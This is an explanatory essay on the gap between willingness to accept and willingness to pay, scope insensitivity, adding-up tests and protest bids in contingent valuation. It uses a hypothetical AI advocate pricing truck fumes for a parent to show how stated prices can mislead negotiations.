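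In its simplest form, loss aversion multiplies the value of whatever a person gives up by a factor λ (lambda). If G is what the good is worth as a gain, in dollars:

WTA = λ × G

WTP = G / λ

The choosers' price of $3.12 is an estimate of G. The sellers' price is 2.3 times as high, which suggests strong aversion to losing a mug. The buyers' price is only slightly lower than the choosers', which suggests little aversion to spending money. Nearly all of the gap between the sellers' and buyers' prices therefore came from the sellers.

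Owning a bare right can apparently have the same effect as owning a mug. In *Eliciting the Endowment Effect under Assigned Ownership*, Barranger, Nair and colleagues (2018) told some people that they owned the legroom on an aeroplane and others that they owned the ability to recline. In this small experiment, people wanted 15 to 20 times as much to give up a right as they would pay to obtain it. Knetsch describes a similar pattern in real insurance choices. Drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between a cheap policy that limited their right to recover damages and a more expensive one that didn't. The cheap policy was the default in New Jersey and the expensive one in Pennsylvania, and overwhelming majorities in both states kept the default.

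Loss aversion may also affect the kind of compensation people want. Knetsch argues that cash feels like a separate gain, whereas a remedy that reduces the harm makes the loss itself smaller. He cites surveys in which people often preferred such remedies. The parent might therefore value an air filter for the bedroom more than its price in cash.

If λ is fixed, though, the ratio of WTA to WTP is λ² for every good. Charles-Cadogan argues that a fixed factor can't explain why the gap would shrink as transactions get larger, and proposes a theory in which the factor changes with transaction size. In the experiments that Horowitz and McConnell collected, the ratio did fall by about one point for every $200 increase in average WTP. An advocate that estimated λ from the parent's small purchases could therefore be wrong about her price for a year of deliveries.

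### Do people misunderstand the procedure?

Kahneman and his colleagues considered loss aversion one of the "fundamental characteristics of preferences" and denied that the gap was a mistake that practice would remove. Plott and Zeiler (2005) suspected in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap* that much of it came from confusion. In ordinary life, sensible sellers ask for more than their minimum and sensible buyers offer less than their maximum. People may keep these habits in an experiment where they would do better to answer truthfully.

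Plott and Zeiler designed a procedure to remove such misunderstandings. People answered anonymously, under rules that rewarded truthful answers. They first had 14 paid practice rounds in which they bought or sold lottery tickets, four of which paid a fixed sum for certain. When they then priced mugs, the gap disappeared.

In a comment on that paper, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment and also found no gap for mugs. But they found one for the lottery tickets under the same procedure, and showed that Plott and Zeiler's unpublished lottery data contained one too. If the procedure had removed the gap for mugs by clearing up confusion, it would be expected to remove the gap for lotteries as well.

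Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that people were untrained when they entered the lottery rounds, because those rounds were themselves the training. They wrote that they had never claimed to remove every gap, but admitted that two sentences in their abstract might mislead someone who read nothing else. They also argued that buyers and sellers seemed to hold different beliefs about how the lotteries would turn out, so the two groups were in effect pricing different things.

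The same could happen with a truck. When the parent considers selling, she may picture an old diesel idling under the window on a still night. When she considers paying, she may picture it driving straight past. Part of the gap between her two prices would then come from assuming different facts, and her advocate could reduce it by telling her which truck is coming and how long it will stay.

The result for mugs has another possible explanation. Plott and Zeiler handed a mug to everyone, including buyers, and told the buyers they could inspect it but did not own it. Holding the mug may have made the buyers as attached to it as the sellers were. In that case the procedure removed the endowment effect itself rather than confusion about the task. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, later tried to reproduce the result for mugs and failed. So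 careful training sometimes removes the gap, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably or that confusion causes the gap.

### When the same person buys and sells

In most of these experiments, some people sold and others bought, but an advocate needs to know how one person's selling and buying prices relate. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) measured both prices in surveys of 4,000 American adults, using lottery tickets worth real money. A typical ticket gave a 50 per cent chance of 10,000 points, worth about $10, and otherwise paid nothing. At one end of the survey, each person owned a ticket and chose between keeping it and selling it at various prices. At the other end, the same person received points and chose whether to spend some of them on a ticket.

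On average, people wanted 90 per cent of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68 per cent to buy it. For the $10 ticket, with an expected value of $5, that would be $4.50 and $3.40. But only 58 per cent of people asked more as sellers than they offered as buyers. Another 12 per cent gave equal prices, and 30 per cent did the reverse, offering more than they asked. Some of these reversals come from rounding, since people chose from lists of prices, and other ways of reading the lists put the share of reversals as low as 15 per cent. But 65 per cent of those who showed a reversal on one ticket also showed it on the other, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the reversals.

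Across people, WTA and WTP were also either unrelated or slightly negatively related. Random answers don't explain this, because people who asked a high price for one ticket also tended to ask a high price for the other. In an earlier paper, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, Chapman and colleagues pooled experiments on university students and found a weak positive correlation of 0.15 to 0.2.

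An advocate therefore can't estimate what the parent would accept by asking what she would pay and multiplying by three or seven. Those ratios are averages over groups, and hers might be one or twenty. The two prices are probably more closely related for fumes than for lottery tickets, since a ticket offers everyone the same money, whereas a parent whose child has asthma will presumably pay more and ask for more than a neighbour without children. Even so, the advocate needs separate evidence for each price.

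The surveys also raise doubts about whether loss aversion causes the gap. If it does, people who dislike bets that could lose them money should have larger gaps. Chapman and colleagues found little sign of this with any of their three measures of loss aversion, except perhaps among people who scored very high on a test of reasoning. Other researchers have found the expected link, including Simon Gächter and his colleagues, in a German study that used a physical object. A 2013 review, *The Endowment Effect*, described loss aversion as the leading explanation.

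A theory called Cautious Utility fits the surveys better. It assumes a person is unsure what a good is worth to her in money. To be safe, she won't sell for less than the highest value she thinks possible, or pay more than the lowest. The parent, whose range is $5 to $20, would then have a WTA of $20 and a WTP of $5. She might have no special dislike of losses, and the gap between the two would shrink as she learned what the fumes do to her son.

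### The law chooses the question

WTA applies if the family holds the right and WTP if it doesn't, so when the gap between them is wide, whether the truck comes can depend on who holds the legal right. Suppose the parent's WTA is $20, her WTP is $5, and a detour would cost the company $15. If the family has a right to clean air, the company would have to offer at least $20, so the truck takes the detour. If trucks may use the street freely, the family would have to offer at least $15 to send the truck away, but the parent will pay only $5, so the truck comes.

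Coase's doctor and confectioner could have made a deal whichever way the court ruled. Here, the gap would prevent a trade even if trading cost nothing. Horowitz and McConnell give a similar example about land. Using an average ratio of about seven between what people ask and what they would pay, they estimate very roughly that seven times as much land would escape development if the public held the development rights as if the public had to buy them from landowners.

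Krier accepts that the endowment effect can keep rights with whoever first receives them, even when bargaining is perfect. He would start from the rights that courts have worked out over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. An advocate should not decide who holds the right by asking for willingness to pay (WTP) or willingness to accept (WTA) according to which suits it. If the family holds the right, using WTP because it is easier to measure would put too low a price on their air. Knetsch makes the same complaint about environmental policy, where officials usually value losses by WTP and sometimes defend the practice as conservative. In his view, the resulting figures are low enough to encourage harmful projects and leave victims with too little compensation.

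### Should the advocate correct the gap?

Krier neither endorses nor rejects the case for correcting the endowment effect. One argument for correcting it is that people can otherwise miss deals that would benefit them. If the parent says $20 out of a habit of asking high but would be content with $9, her advocate will refuse $15 and she will lose a gain of $6. She might also be embarrassed to learn that her price for the same truck depends on which question her advocate asked.

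Some evidence supports this view. Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller gaps among people who had practice in valuing the good, and even Kahneman and his colleagues did not expect a gap for goods that people hold in order to resell them. A mug dealer, for example, has to be willing to part with his stock. An advocate that trades all day could handle the parent's affairs with the same detachment.

But the parent isn't a dealer holding goods to resell. Her family breathes the clean air, and if giving it up feels worse than never having had it, the payment has to make up for that feeling too. When the family holds the right, correcting a high WTA can only lower the price at which the truck gets in. The delivery company benefits every time, and so might the company that supplies the advocate, if it earns a fee on each deal. The parent would want good evidence that her price was mistaken before accepting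 a correction that always favours the other side.

The advocate also can't correct the gap by averaging the two prices. For the woman with money and quiet, the right prices for the worst noise were 900 if she sold her quiet and 90 if she bought it. The average, 495, is wrong for both deals. An advocate that mistook the gap for a bias and accepted 495 for her quiet would leave her much worse off.

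Leaving the price to the advocate's own judgement could introduce a different bias. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that small open language models, when asked to price ordinary goods such as a ceramic mug, set lower prices for selling than for buying. An advocate with this bias could lose money by buying rights and selling them back for less.

The advocate would have to know why the gap exists to correct it properly. Suppose again that the parent asks $20 to accept the fumes but would pay only $5 to avoid them, and that the company offers $15. If she was haggling and would be content with $9, the advocate should accept. If she needs $20 to make up for the loss, accepting leaves her $5 worse off. If she pictured a dirtier truck than the one that is coming, the advocate should describe the real truck and ask again. And if she said $20 because she doesn't know what the fumes do to her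 son, she may need medical advice before the advocate negotiates a price.

The advocate could borrow from the experiments to look for clues. It could explain that she isn't haggling and let her practise with small sums, as Plott and Zeiler did. It could also ask her to imagine, like the choosers, that she has neither the clean air nor the money yet and can pick one. If she then says $9, the other $11 comes from already having the right. That still wouldn't make the $11 an error. She may be exaggerating how much she would mind giving up the clean air, or she may be accurately reporting a feeling that only she can know.

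## Does the stated price grow with the size of the harm?

The parent has so far priced one truck, but her advocate would also need prices for a second truck, a fiftieth and a year of deliveries. It can't ask her about every contract, so it would have to estimate most prices from a few answers. That works only if her price grows sensibly with the amount of harm, and in many surveys people's prices hardly grow at all. Suppose she wants $10 a day to let in one truck and $12 a day to let in fifty. The delivery company would owe her $500 a day under fifty one-truck contracts, but only $12 a day under a single contract for the same fifty trucks.

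Economists have used the word "embedding" for several different patterns, and Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, thinks this has caused a great deal of confusion. In the narrow sense, an embedding effect means that people value the same thing differently alone than as part of something larger. The parent might want $10 for a truck when asked only about that truck, but attribute only $1 of her $30 price for all the street's traffic to it. Scope insensitivity means that the price barely changes with the amount, like her $10 and $12. Prices fail to add up if her price for one truck, plus her price for a second after the first has come and she has taken the money, differs from her price for both together.

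Standard theory allows for a good deal of embedding, because what a person has already bought or sold affects what the next thing is worth to her. It allows for a flat price only if the extra trucks make little difference to her. It doesn't allow the price of the whole to differ from the sum of the prices of its parts, when each part is priced after the earlier ones have been bought or sold.

### Rescue equipment, birds and car safety

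A short telephone survey around Vancouver started much of the argument. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, asked one group of residents what they would pay for better environmental services, a long list that included wilderness areas, clean water and preparing for disasters. They then asked how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that share to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third priced only the rescue equipment. There were between 66 and 78 people in each group. These were their average answers, with medians in brackets:

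| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 ($50) | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 ($10) | $152 ($50) | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 ($1) | $75 ($16) | $123 ($25) |

The groups started with packages of very different sizes, yet their first answers averaged $136, $152 and $123. Bishop (2018) reports in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* that the medians did not differ significantly. This lack of response to size is called scope insensitivity. The bottom row shows the embedding effect, as respondents valued the same rescue equipment at $123 by itself and $14 at the end of the long list. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that values obtained this way are arbitrary.

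Carson replies that the second group heard a long description of disaster preparedness, and the first group had little reason to assume that their list included all of it. He also notes that the median for rescue equipment was half that for the larger disaster package. For the bottom row, economic theory predicts that people will pay less for something after they have paid for other things, but other economists doubt that this could explain such large drops.

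The best-known study of scope, which Exxon paid for after the Exxon Valdez spill, is *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). It asked 1,205 people in two shopping malls near Atlanta what they would pay for wire-net covers to keep migrating waterfowl out of ponds of waste oil. About 400 people read that the covers would prevent 2,000 bird deaths a year, another 400 read 20,000, and the rest read 200,000. According to Carson, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

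The questionnaires also gave each number as a share of the bird population, using the phrases "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". People who cared about the survival of the flock rather than each bird might see little difference between these. Carson thinks many professional ecologists would have answered the same way. When Hanemann later repeated the study in a mall with 1 per cent and 10 per cent of the population at risk, people offered substantially more for the larger share. This explanation is a good defence of the respondents, but it also means that a description can hide a hundredfold difference in the number of birds. Similarly, an advocate that describes fifty trucks as "a 2 per cent rise in local traffic" may get much the same price as it would for one truck.

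A few very large answers can also hide a pattern. The psychologists David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questions to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122, which do not rise in order. When Carson removed the two largest answers, the averages became $54, $62 and $88. After trimming extreme answers in the original study, he also found some response to the number of birds, but he still counts that study as evidence of insensitivity.

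People can be just as insensitive to the size of a risk when they are protecting themselves. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes a survey about imaginary car safety devices. One device cut the risk of injury by 4 in 100,000 and another by 12 in 100,000. People would pay only about 20 per cent more for three times the protection.

### Why might a price stay flat?

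Some explanations treat the flat price as a mistake. People may, for example, mistake the survey question for a donation request, and a $20 donation does about $20 worth of good however large the problem is. Or they may forget similar goods they would also want to pay for.

In other explanations, the stated price is the person's true price. Someone who can spare only $100 for safety can't pay ten times as much for ten times the protection. And if one wilderness area can substitute for another, saving the second may matter less than saving the first.

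In *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments to separate these explanations. To test the donation idea, they told people that the programme had a fixed size and would go ahead only if more than half of them were willing to pay their share of its cost. This did not make people's prices more sensitive to quantity.

To test the idea of a limited budget, the researchers asked people for a price per death prevented instead of a total. Suppose someone would pay $50 for a device that prevents one death a year per million drivers, and $60 for a device that prevents ten. Her price per death has fallen from $50 to $6. If that fall is real, she should also give a much lower price per death for the second device when asked for it directly. But people gave about the same price per death whether the device prevented one death or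 ten. An advocate that asks the parent for a price "per truck" may likewise hear $10 whether it is asking about one truck or fifty.

The most relevant result for an advocate concerns willingness to accept. Baron reports that people wanted less than twice as much money to give up two goods as to give up one. Limited budgets can't explain this, because nobody needs a budget to receive money. Substitution predicts the opposite, because if two wilderness areas can substitute for each other, people should want more to give up the second than the first.

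Forgetting about similar goods had a small effect. In one experiment, people priced insurance for organ transplants and for expensive cancer treatments. They would pay $155 for both together, but their separate prices added up to $180. When the researchers first reminded people of the whole range of medical insurance, they would pay $163 for both together, and their separate prices added up to $165.

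Baron and Greene think the main reason is that people respond to how important a kind of thing seems and give too little attention to how much of it there is, which is close to the view that dollar answers express attitudes. Their explanation fits an experiment on cuts to government programmes, in which people's prices depended more on the size of a cut when they had to choose the percentage themselves. If the same is true of the parent, her $10 and $12 both mean roughly that she minds trucks a lot, and neither depends much on the number of trucks.

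### Warm glow

Kahneman and Knetsch's own explanation was that people were buying moral satisfaction. They connected this with "warm glow", the economist James Andreoni's term for the benefit people get from the act of giving.

Bishop argues that warm glow in Andreoni's sense would rarely produce these results. Suppose a woman donates $20 to protect grizzly bears, and another donor then gives $20 less, so the bears are no better off. Whatever she would still pay to be the one who gives is warm glow. If she also cares about the bears, she values a larger programme more than a smaller one. Only someone who cares about nothing but the glow would pay the same for both, and for that person the flat price would be correct. Bishop also finds nothing in Andreoni's theory that would make rescue equipment less valuable when it is part of a longer list.

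He thinks many critics meant instead that people in a survey enjoy supporting a good cause because nobody will collect the money. But then it is hard to see why the first group in Vancouver stopped at $29 for disaster preparedness, when a larger answer would have felt better and cost them nothing.

Embedding also occurs when people aren't supporting a good cause. Ian Bateman and colleagues sold vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal, and Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen sold bundles of orange juice, pens and a disposable camera. Buyers paid real money under rules that rewarded truthful answers, but the amount they would pay for an item still depended on whether they priced it alone or as part of a bundle. When Clark and Friesen's bundles went to charity instead, the effect disappeared, which is the opposite of what we would expect if warm glow caused embedding.

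Bishop considers two laboratory studies suggestive at best. If he is right, though, the problem is worse for an advocate than for a survey researcher. Researchers could avoid warm glow by keeping good causes out of their surveys, but an effect that appears when people buy orange juice could easily appear when they sell access to their street.

A seller might also feel the opposite of warm glow. Perhaps the parent dislikes taking any money for her son's air, and wants $9.96 to make up for that, plus about 4 cents for each truck. Her prices of $10 and $12 would then both be accurate. An advocate that sees only the two prices can't tell this dislike from inattention.

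### Do better surveys solve the problem?

Carson found more than 30 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different values for different amounts of a good. He concludes that insensitivity to amount is avoidable, and blames most failures on small samples, poor descriptions, or surveys by telephone and in shopping malls. In two large in-person surveys, one on DDT deposits off Los Angeles and one on a conservation zone in Australia, people said they would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme as for the smaller one.

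He also argues that some answers that look odd are sensible. In one study, people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75 per cent of them, probably because they did not believe that anyone could save them all. In another, people in northern Wisconsin would pay more for a population of 300 wolves than for one of 800. Many feared that 800 wolves would threaten pets, livestock and deer. People who valued three rises in the level of California's Mono Lake put little value on the last, which would have toppled many of its famous rock towers.

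The Mono Lake survey asked the same people about all three levels. Surveys of this kind almost always find that people pay attention to quantity, but critics reply that people are just trying to look consistent. The noise experiments support the critics to some extent. Each person's prices rose steadily with the length of the noise, but people whose first noise was short gave about the same first price as people whose first noise was long. An advocate has only one principal, so it can't compare separate groups in this way. If she asks a higher price for fifty trucks than for one, that alone is weak evidence that she has thought about the difference.

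A later count was less favourable to the surveys. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, describes a 2012 review by Desvousges, Mathews and Train in which only a little more than a third of studies clearly passed a scope test and many of the others had mixed results. Whitehead objects that this way of counting penalises honest reporting. One of his own papers counted as a pass after a journal made him cut the analyses in which the effect sometimes vanished, while another counted as mixed because he had kept such analyses in. His complaint is fair, but it also suggests that some of the published passes are less solid than they look.

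One of the most ambitious surveys since then concerned the 2010 blowout of BP's Deepwater Horizon oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. Bishop, Carson, Hanemann and others, including Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the bird study, published it in *Science* in 2017. Some people read about damage to marshes, birds and recreation. Others also read about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, young fish and young sea turtles. Households would pay an average of $136 to prevent the shorter list of harms and $153 to prevent the longer one. For the whole country, the $153 average came to about $17.2 billion.

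Respondents put a higher price on the longer list, as they should. It is harder to say whether $17 is enough for the extra animals. An ordinary scope test checks only whether the price rises, so even a tiny rise can pass if there are enough respondents.

Whitehead suggests judging the size of the rise with a scope elasticity. One way to calculate it is:

scope elasticity = ln(larger price ÷ smaller price) / ln(larger amount ÷ smaller amount)

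An elasticity of 0 means that the price doesn't change, and 1 means that it grows in proportion to the amount. Applied to the studies above, to a survey on wilderness areas that Baron cites, and to the parent, the formula gives:

| | Amount multiplied by | Price multiplied by | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Trucks (the parent) | 50 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| Wilderness areas | 57 | 1.57 | 0.11 |
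| Car safety | 3 | 1.20 | 0.17 |

Nobody should expect exactly 1. A person's willingness to pay often grows more slowly than the amount, because the first wilderness area matters more to her than the fifty-seventh. But this defence works in reverse for someone who is selling. The woman whose wellbeing was her money (100) multiplied by her quiet (10) needed 100 to accept the loss of five units of quiet. To accept the loss of one unit, she needs:

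(100 + WTA) × 9 = 1,000, so WTA = 11.1

Her price is nine times as high when the loss is five times as large, an elasticity of about 1.4. A flat price would be a serious mistake for her.

Some harms level off. Once a truck has woken a child, a second truck a minute later can't wake him again. So the parent's $12 for fifty trucks might be right if they all come within ten minutes, but probably not if they come throughout the night.

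### Adding up

Prices that add up are a matter of arithmetic in standard theory. Let p₁ be the parent's lowest price for a first truck, and p₂ her lowest price for a second truck after she has breathed the first one's fumes and received p₁. With v again standing for how well off she is:

v(y + p₁, one truck) = v(y, no truck)

v(y + p₁ + p₂, two trucks) = v(y + p₁, one truck)

Together these mean that p₁ + p₂ leaves her exactly as well off with two trucks as with none, so it must be her price for both. This holds whether the second truck bothers her more or less than the first, but only if p₂ is her price after the first truck has come and she has been paid p₁.

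The woman with money and quiet shows how much these conditions matter. She loses five units of quiet, one at a time, and the table prices each loss in three ways:

| Quiet falls from | Priced as if it were the first loss | Priced after earlier losses, but before any payment | Priced after earlier losses and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 9 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 9 to 8 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
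| 8 to 7 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 17.9 |
| 7 to 6 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 23.8 |
| 6 to 5 | 11.1 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Total | 55.6 | 74.6 | 100 |

Only the advocate in the last column collects the 100 she needs. An advocate that prices every loss as if it were the first collects 55.6. One that accounts for the earlier losses but not for the payments she has already received for them collects 74.6. The payments matter because she now has more money as well as less quiet, so it takes more money to make up for each further unit of quiet she loses.

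In surveys, the price people state often grows little or not at all with the size of the harm. Baron describes a study in which people would pay little more, if anything, to protect three wilderness areas than to protect one. The researchers told other people that one or two areas were already safe, and these people offered as much for the next area as people had offered for the first. The prices for the three areas taken one at a time therefore added up to far more than the price for all three together.

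Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, ran a more careful test. They divided a programme to improve water quality into parts and asked people to value each part as an addition to the earlier ones, using a survey design meant to encourage truthful answers. The values of the parts still did not add up to the value of the whole programme. They conclude that either people did not answer truthfully or their real preferences do not follow standard theory.

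Whitehead, in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates in "An adding up test"*, disputes that the survey could support either conclusion. In such a survey, each person says yes or no to one cost, and the share of yeses should fall as the cost rises. Whitehead objects that the share did not fall steadily and that too many people still said yes at high costs. When that happens, the average depends heavily on the statistical method. Whitehead tried three other methods on the water survey, and in two of them the whole did not differ significantly from the sum of its parts. An older oil-spill survey, by the team that ran the bird study, also drew many yeses at a high cost. In that survey, 34 per cent of people agreed to pay $1,000 when asked yes or no, but only 3 per cent named a figure that high when they chose their own.

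Whitehead later admitted that his published comment on the survey had compared margins of error in a way that can miss a real difference. He says his conclusion survives the correction because the margins are so wide that the sum of the parts falls inside the margin for the whole. But margins that wide could also hide a large mismatch, so the survey gives little support to either side. Both sides had also worked on the Deepwater Horizon case. According to Whitehead, BP had paid Desvousges, Mathews and Train to discredit contingent valuation, while he had consulted for the state of Florida.

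Carson's more basic objection is that the test asks people to imagine they have already received and paid for the first part. He adds that people's prices also fail to add up when they buy ordinary food. This suggests that surveys aren't unusually bad, but an advocate needs prices that add up, so the failure is a problem for it whatever the cause.

An advocate has one advantage over a survey because it can ask the parent about the second truck after the first has come and the company has paid, so she doesn't have to imagine anything. It could then compare the total for the two trucks with the price she gave earlier for both.

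### Thousands of small contracts

Suppose the parent's advocate accepts her stated prices of $10 for one truck and $12 for fifty, and each truck could take a detour for $5. If the trucks' agents negotiate one at a time, every truck takes the detour because it costs less than her $10 fee. If the company asks for a single contract, it can send all fifty trucks down her street for $12 instead of spending $250 on detours. The amount of fumes the family breathes therefore depends on how the company divides the deal.

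A company can also gain by splitting a deal up. If it wanted five units of the other woman's quiet, it could buy them through five subsidiaries for 11.1 each, provided her advocate treats each buyer as the first. She would receive 55.6 for a loss that takes 100 to make up for. So a company would ask for one large contract when a person's price rises too little with the size of the harm, and for many small ones when her advocate ignores the harm from earlier contracts.

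To avoid the first problem, the advocate needs a price list that the parent has thought about. Baron recommends asking people to price a range of amounts of harm, then asking how much harm they would accept for a given price. The advocate could ask the parent how many trucks a day she would accept for $100. If she says twelve, she can't also mean that fifty are fine for $12, and the advocate should show her the conflict and ask again. If she minds taking money at all more than she minds the trucks, she can then say so, and say whether she would want the $9.96 once or every time.

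Raising the price as quiet runs out avoids the second problem, but only if the advocate keeps one running total of the quiet used up by all buyers. The total should include music, building work and anything else that uses up the same quiet, even if other companies cause it.

The fifth buyer would then pay 33.3 for what the first got for 11.1. The advocate could instead charge everyone the same fee, but only if it knows how many buyers to expect. If it expects five and charges each of them 20, it collects the 100 that the woman needs. If eight come, it collects 160, but she needs 400. It could set the fee at the end of the month, once it knows the number of buyers, but then the trucks' agents would have to choose a route without knowing what it will cost.

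## What should an advocate do when a person refuses to name a price?

So far the parent has answered every question with a figure, however uncertain, but many people won't give one. When her advocate asks how much she would accept to let a diesel truck drive past her son's window, she might instead say a million dollars, or tell it not to ask again. Neither answer helps the advocate decide whether to accept an offer of $15.

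Economists call a refusal to name a price a protest bid. The term also covers a zero or an enormous figure given to reject the question rather than to state a value. In surveys of what people would pay, protesters mostly say zero, even if they care a lot about what is being valued. In surveys of what payment people would accept for a harm, zero would mean taking the harm for free, so protesters refuse every offer or name an absurd sum.

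### Who counts as a protester?

Researchers usually identify protesters by asking people why they said no. Halstead, Luloff and Stevens (1992), in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, asked New England households whether they would give a certain amount each year to protect wildlife such as the bald eagle. Anyone who said no then chose a reason. "The bald eagle is not worth anything to me" counted as a true zero. Answering that the money should come from taxes and licence fees, or that eagles mattered but the person refused to put a dollar value on them, counted as a protest. Of 305 people, 207 gave zero, and 98 of those were protesting by this definition. Another 42 per cent of those who gave zero chose "other", so the true number of protesters could be higher. Halstead and colleagues also worried that some people had picked whichever reason sounded best.

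Somebody has to decide which reasons count as protests, and researchers disagree. In *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases*, 57 per cent of those who gave zero said that paying was the government's job, and the researchers dropped them all as protesters. *Estimating the economic value of ultrafine particles information* (2021) counted only people who said they had too little information to judge as protesters, and kept them as zeros in its main analysis. *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia* treats "I already donate to another cause" as a true zero, but "I would not donate to any fund like this" as a protest.

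Reported protest rates therefore vary widely. Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, collected 254 samples from 157 studies and found that most studies did not adequately report how they had identified and handled protesters. The average rate in this collection was 18 per cent and the highest was 59 per cent, according to Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*. Frey and Pirscher also surveyed 1,335 people in Germany about the welfare of farm animals, and asked them to explain their answers even if they had offered to pay. About 32 per cent were protesting, but only 8 per cent were protesting and offered zero. So the parent may be protesting even when she names a price.

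*Multi-country willingness to pay study on road-traffic environmental health effects*, a survey about harms much like the parent's, reports protest rates of 9 per cent for air pollution from traffic and 11 per cent for noise. Among the reasons for paying nothing to reduce the pollution, 30 per cent were that transport prices should include the cost, 30 per cent that the government should pay, and 20 per cent that it is wrong in principle to put money on health. About half of all respondents said they didn't know what they would pay. An advocate would need to distinguish not knowing from refusing, because more information might help a person who is unsure but might only annoy one who refuses.

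There is much less evidence about refusing to accept money. Villanueva, Glenk and Rodríguez-Entrena (2016), in *Serial non-participation and ecosystem services providers' preferences towards incentive-based schemes*, reviewed 51 studies of what landowners would accept for protecting the environment, and only 12 reported anything about protests. They also analysed interviews with 327 olive farmers in southern Spain. Each farmer made eight choices, each time picking one of two environmental contracts, which paid €100 to €400 per hectare a year, or neither. Of the 327 farmers, 67, about a fifth, turned down every contract. The researchers judged 35 to be protesting and 32 to be "very high takers", who would sign for more money than any contract offered.

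In *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* (2021), more than 40 per cent of participants refused to put a price on personal data, no matter how the researchers presented the deal.

### What a refusal can mean

The parent might object to how the money would reach her. Perhaps she distrusts the company that runs the payment system, or finds it grubby to collect a fee each time a truck goes by. If so, she might name $9 once her advocate suggests another arrangement. Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff (2010) combined ten surveys in *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys*. Protests were less common when people would pay through a tax and more common when they had to name their own figure. People with children at home protested more often than others, which the researchers had not expected.

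Or she might think the delivery company has no right to ask. Collins and Rosenberger put the buyer's version of this objection as "Why should I pay to clean up a problem that someone else created?" A seller can similarly object that nobody should be able to buy permission to pollute her street. She might let a neighbour's old diesel van through without objecting and still turn down $500 from the company.

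She might also regard her son's health as something she can't sell to anyone. Or she might be bargaining, and refuse $10 because she expects an offer of $30.

An advocate may not be able to tell from her words which of these she means. Villanueva and colleagues discuss farmers who said they did not want limits on how they farmed, "irrespective of the level of payment". An earlier study had classed them as protesters. Villanueva and colleagues would class them as very high takers, because the payments on offer were too low to make them sign. But they admit that the answer is ambiguous, because the farmers could have meant only the payments in the survey. If they meant any payment at all, they would be protesters.

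### When no amount is enough

Economists describe one kind of absolute refusal with lexicographic preferences. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A parent with lexicographic preferences for clean air would compare any two situations by their air alone, and would consider money only if the air was equally clean in both. Then, however large the payment:

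v(y + payment, truck) < v(y, no truck)

She has no reservation price, because no payment makes the two sides equal.

Taken literally, this preference would make her behave very oddly. She could never drive her son through traffic to a birthday party, yet she should accept ten million dollars for one truck if the money would let her move him somewhere with cleaner air, since that would give him more of what she puts first. Villanueva and colleagues think that some of the olive farmers had lexicographic preferences, because these farmers rejected every contract, and all of the contracts required planting cover crops. But the researchers also classify them as very high takers, who by definition have a price. The offers stopped at €400, so they can't show whether a farmer would have signed for €4,000.

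Many refusals probably apply to some amounts of harm but not others. The woman whose wellbeing was her money multiplied by her quiet would sell one unit of quiet for 11.1, but no sum would persuade her to give up all ten. An advocate that asked her only about losing all her quiet would wrongly conclude that she would not sell any of it.

Psychologists offer a different explanation, that people find the comparison itself offensive. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a taboo trade-off as weighing a sacred value, such as a life, against money. In a tragic trade-off, both sides are sacred, as when a doctor can save only one of two children.

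In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to give a five-year-old called Johnny a liver transplant. In some versions he could instead spend the $1 million on other hospital needs, and in others he could save another boy. The researchers combined readers' ratings of the director into an outrage score from 1 to 7. The score averaged 1.51 when he quickly chose Johnny over the money, and 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought. The pattern reversed for the choice between two boys, where the average was 4.37 after a quick decision and 3.18 after a slow one. People also said they were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign after reading about the director weighing Johnny's life against money, which Tetlock and colleagues interpret as a kind of moral cleansing.

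If the parent feels this way, an advocate that keeps returning with slightly better offers will make matters worse, because each offer makes her think longer about selling her son's health. She may still be willing to let an ambulance through for free, since she is then weighing one person's health against another's. This would fit Krier's story, in which everyone on the street drops their price for the neighbour in labour.

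An advocate can't tell from the type of harm who will be offended. In another of the experiments, students from campus political groups judged deals such as selling votes, organs or adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. The groups were small (only 12 libertarians), and nobody in either experiment faced a real offer. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that people may say something has infinite value but act otherwise.

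### Money for a nuclear waste site

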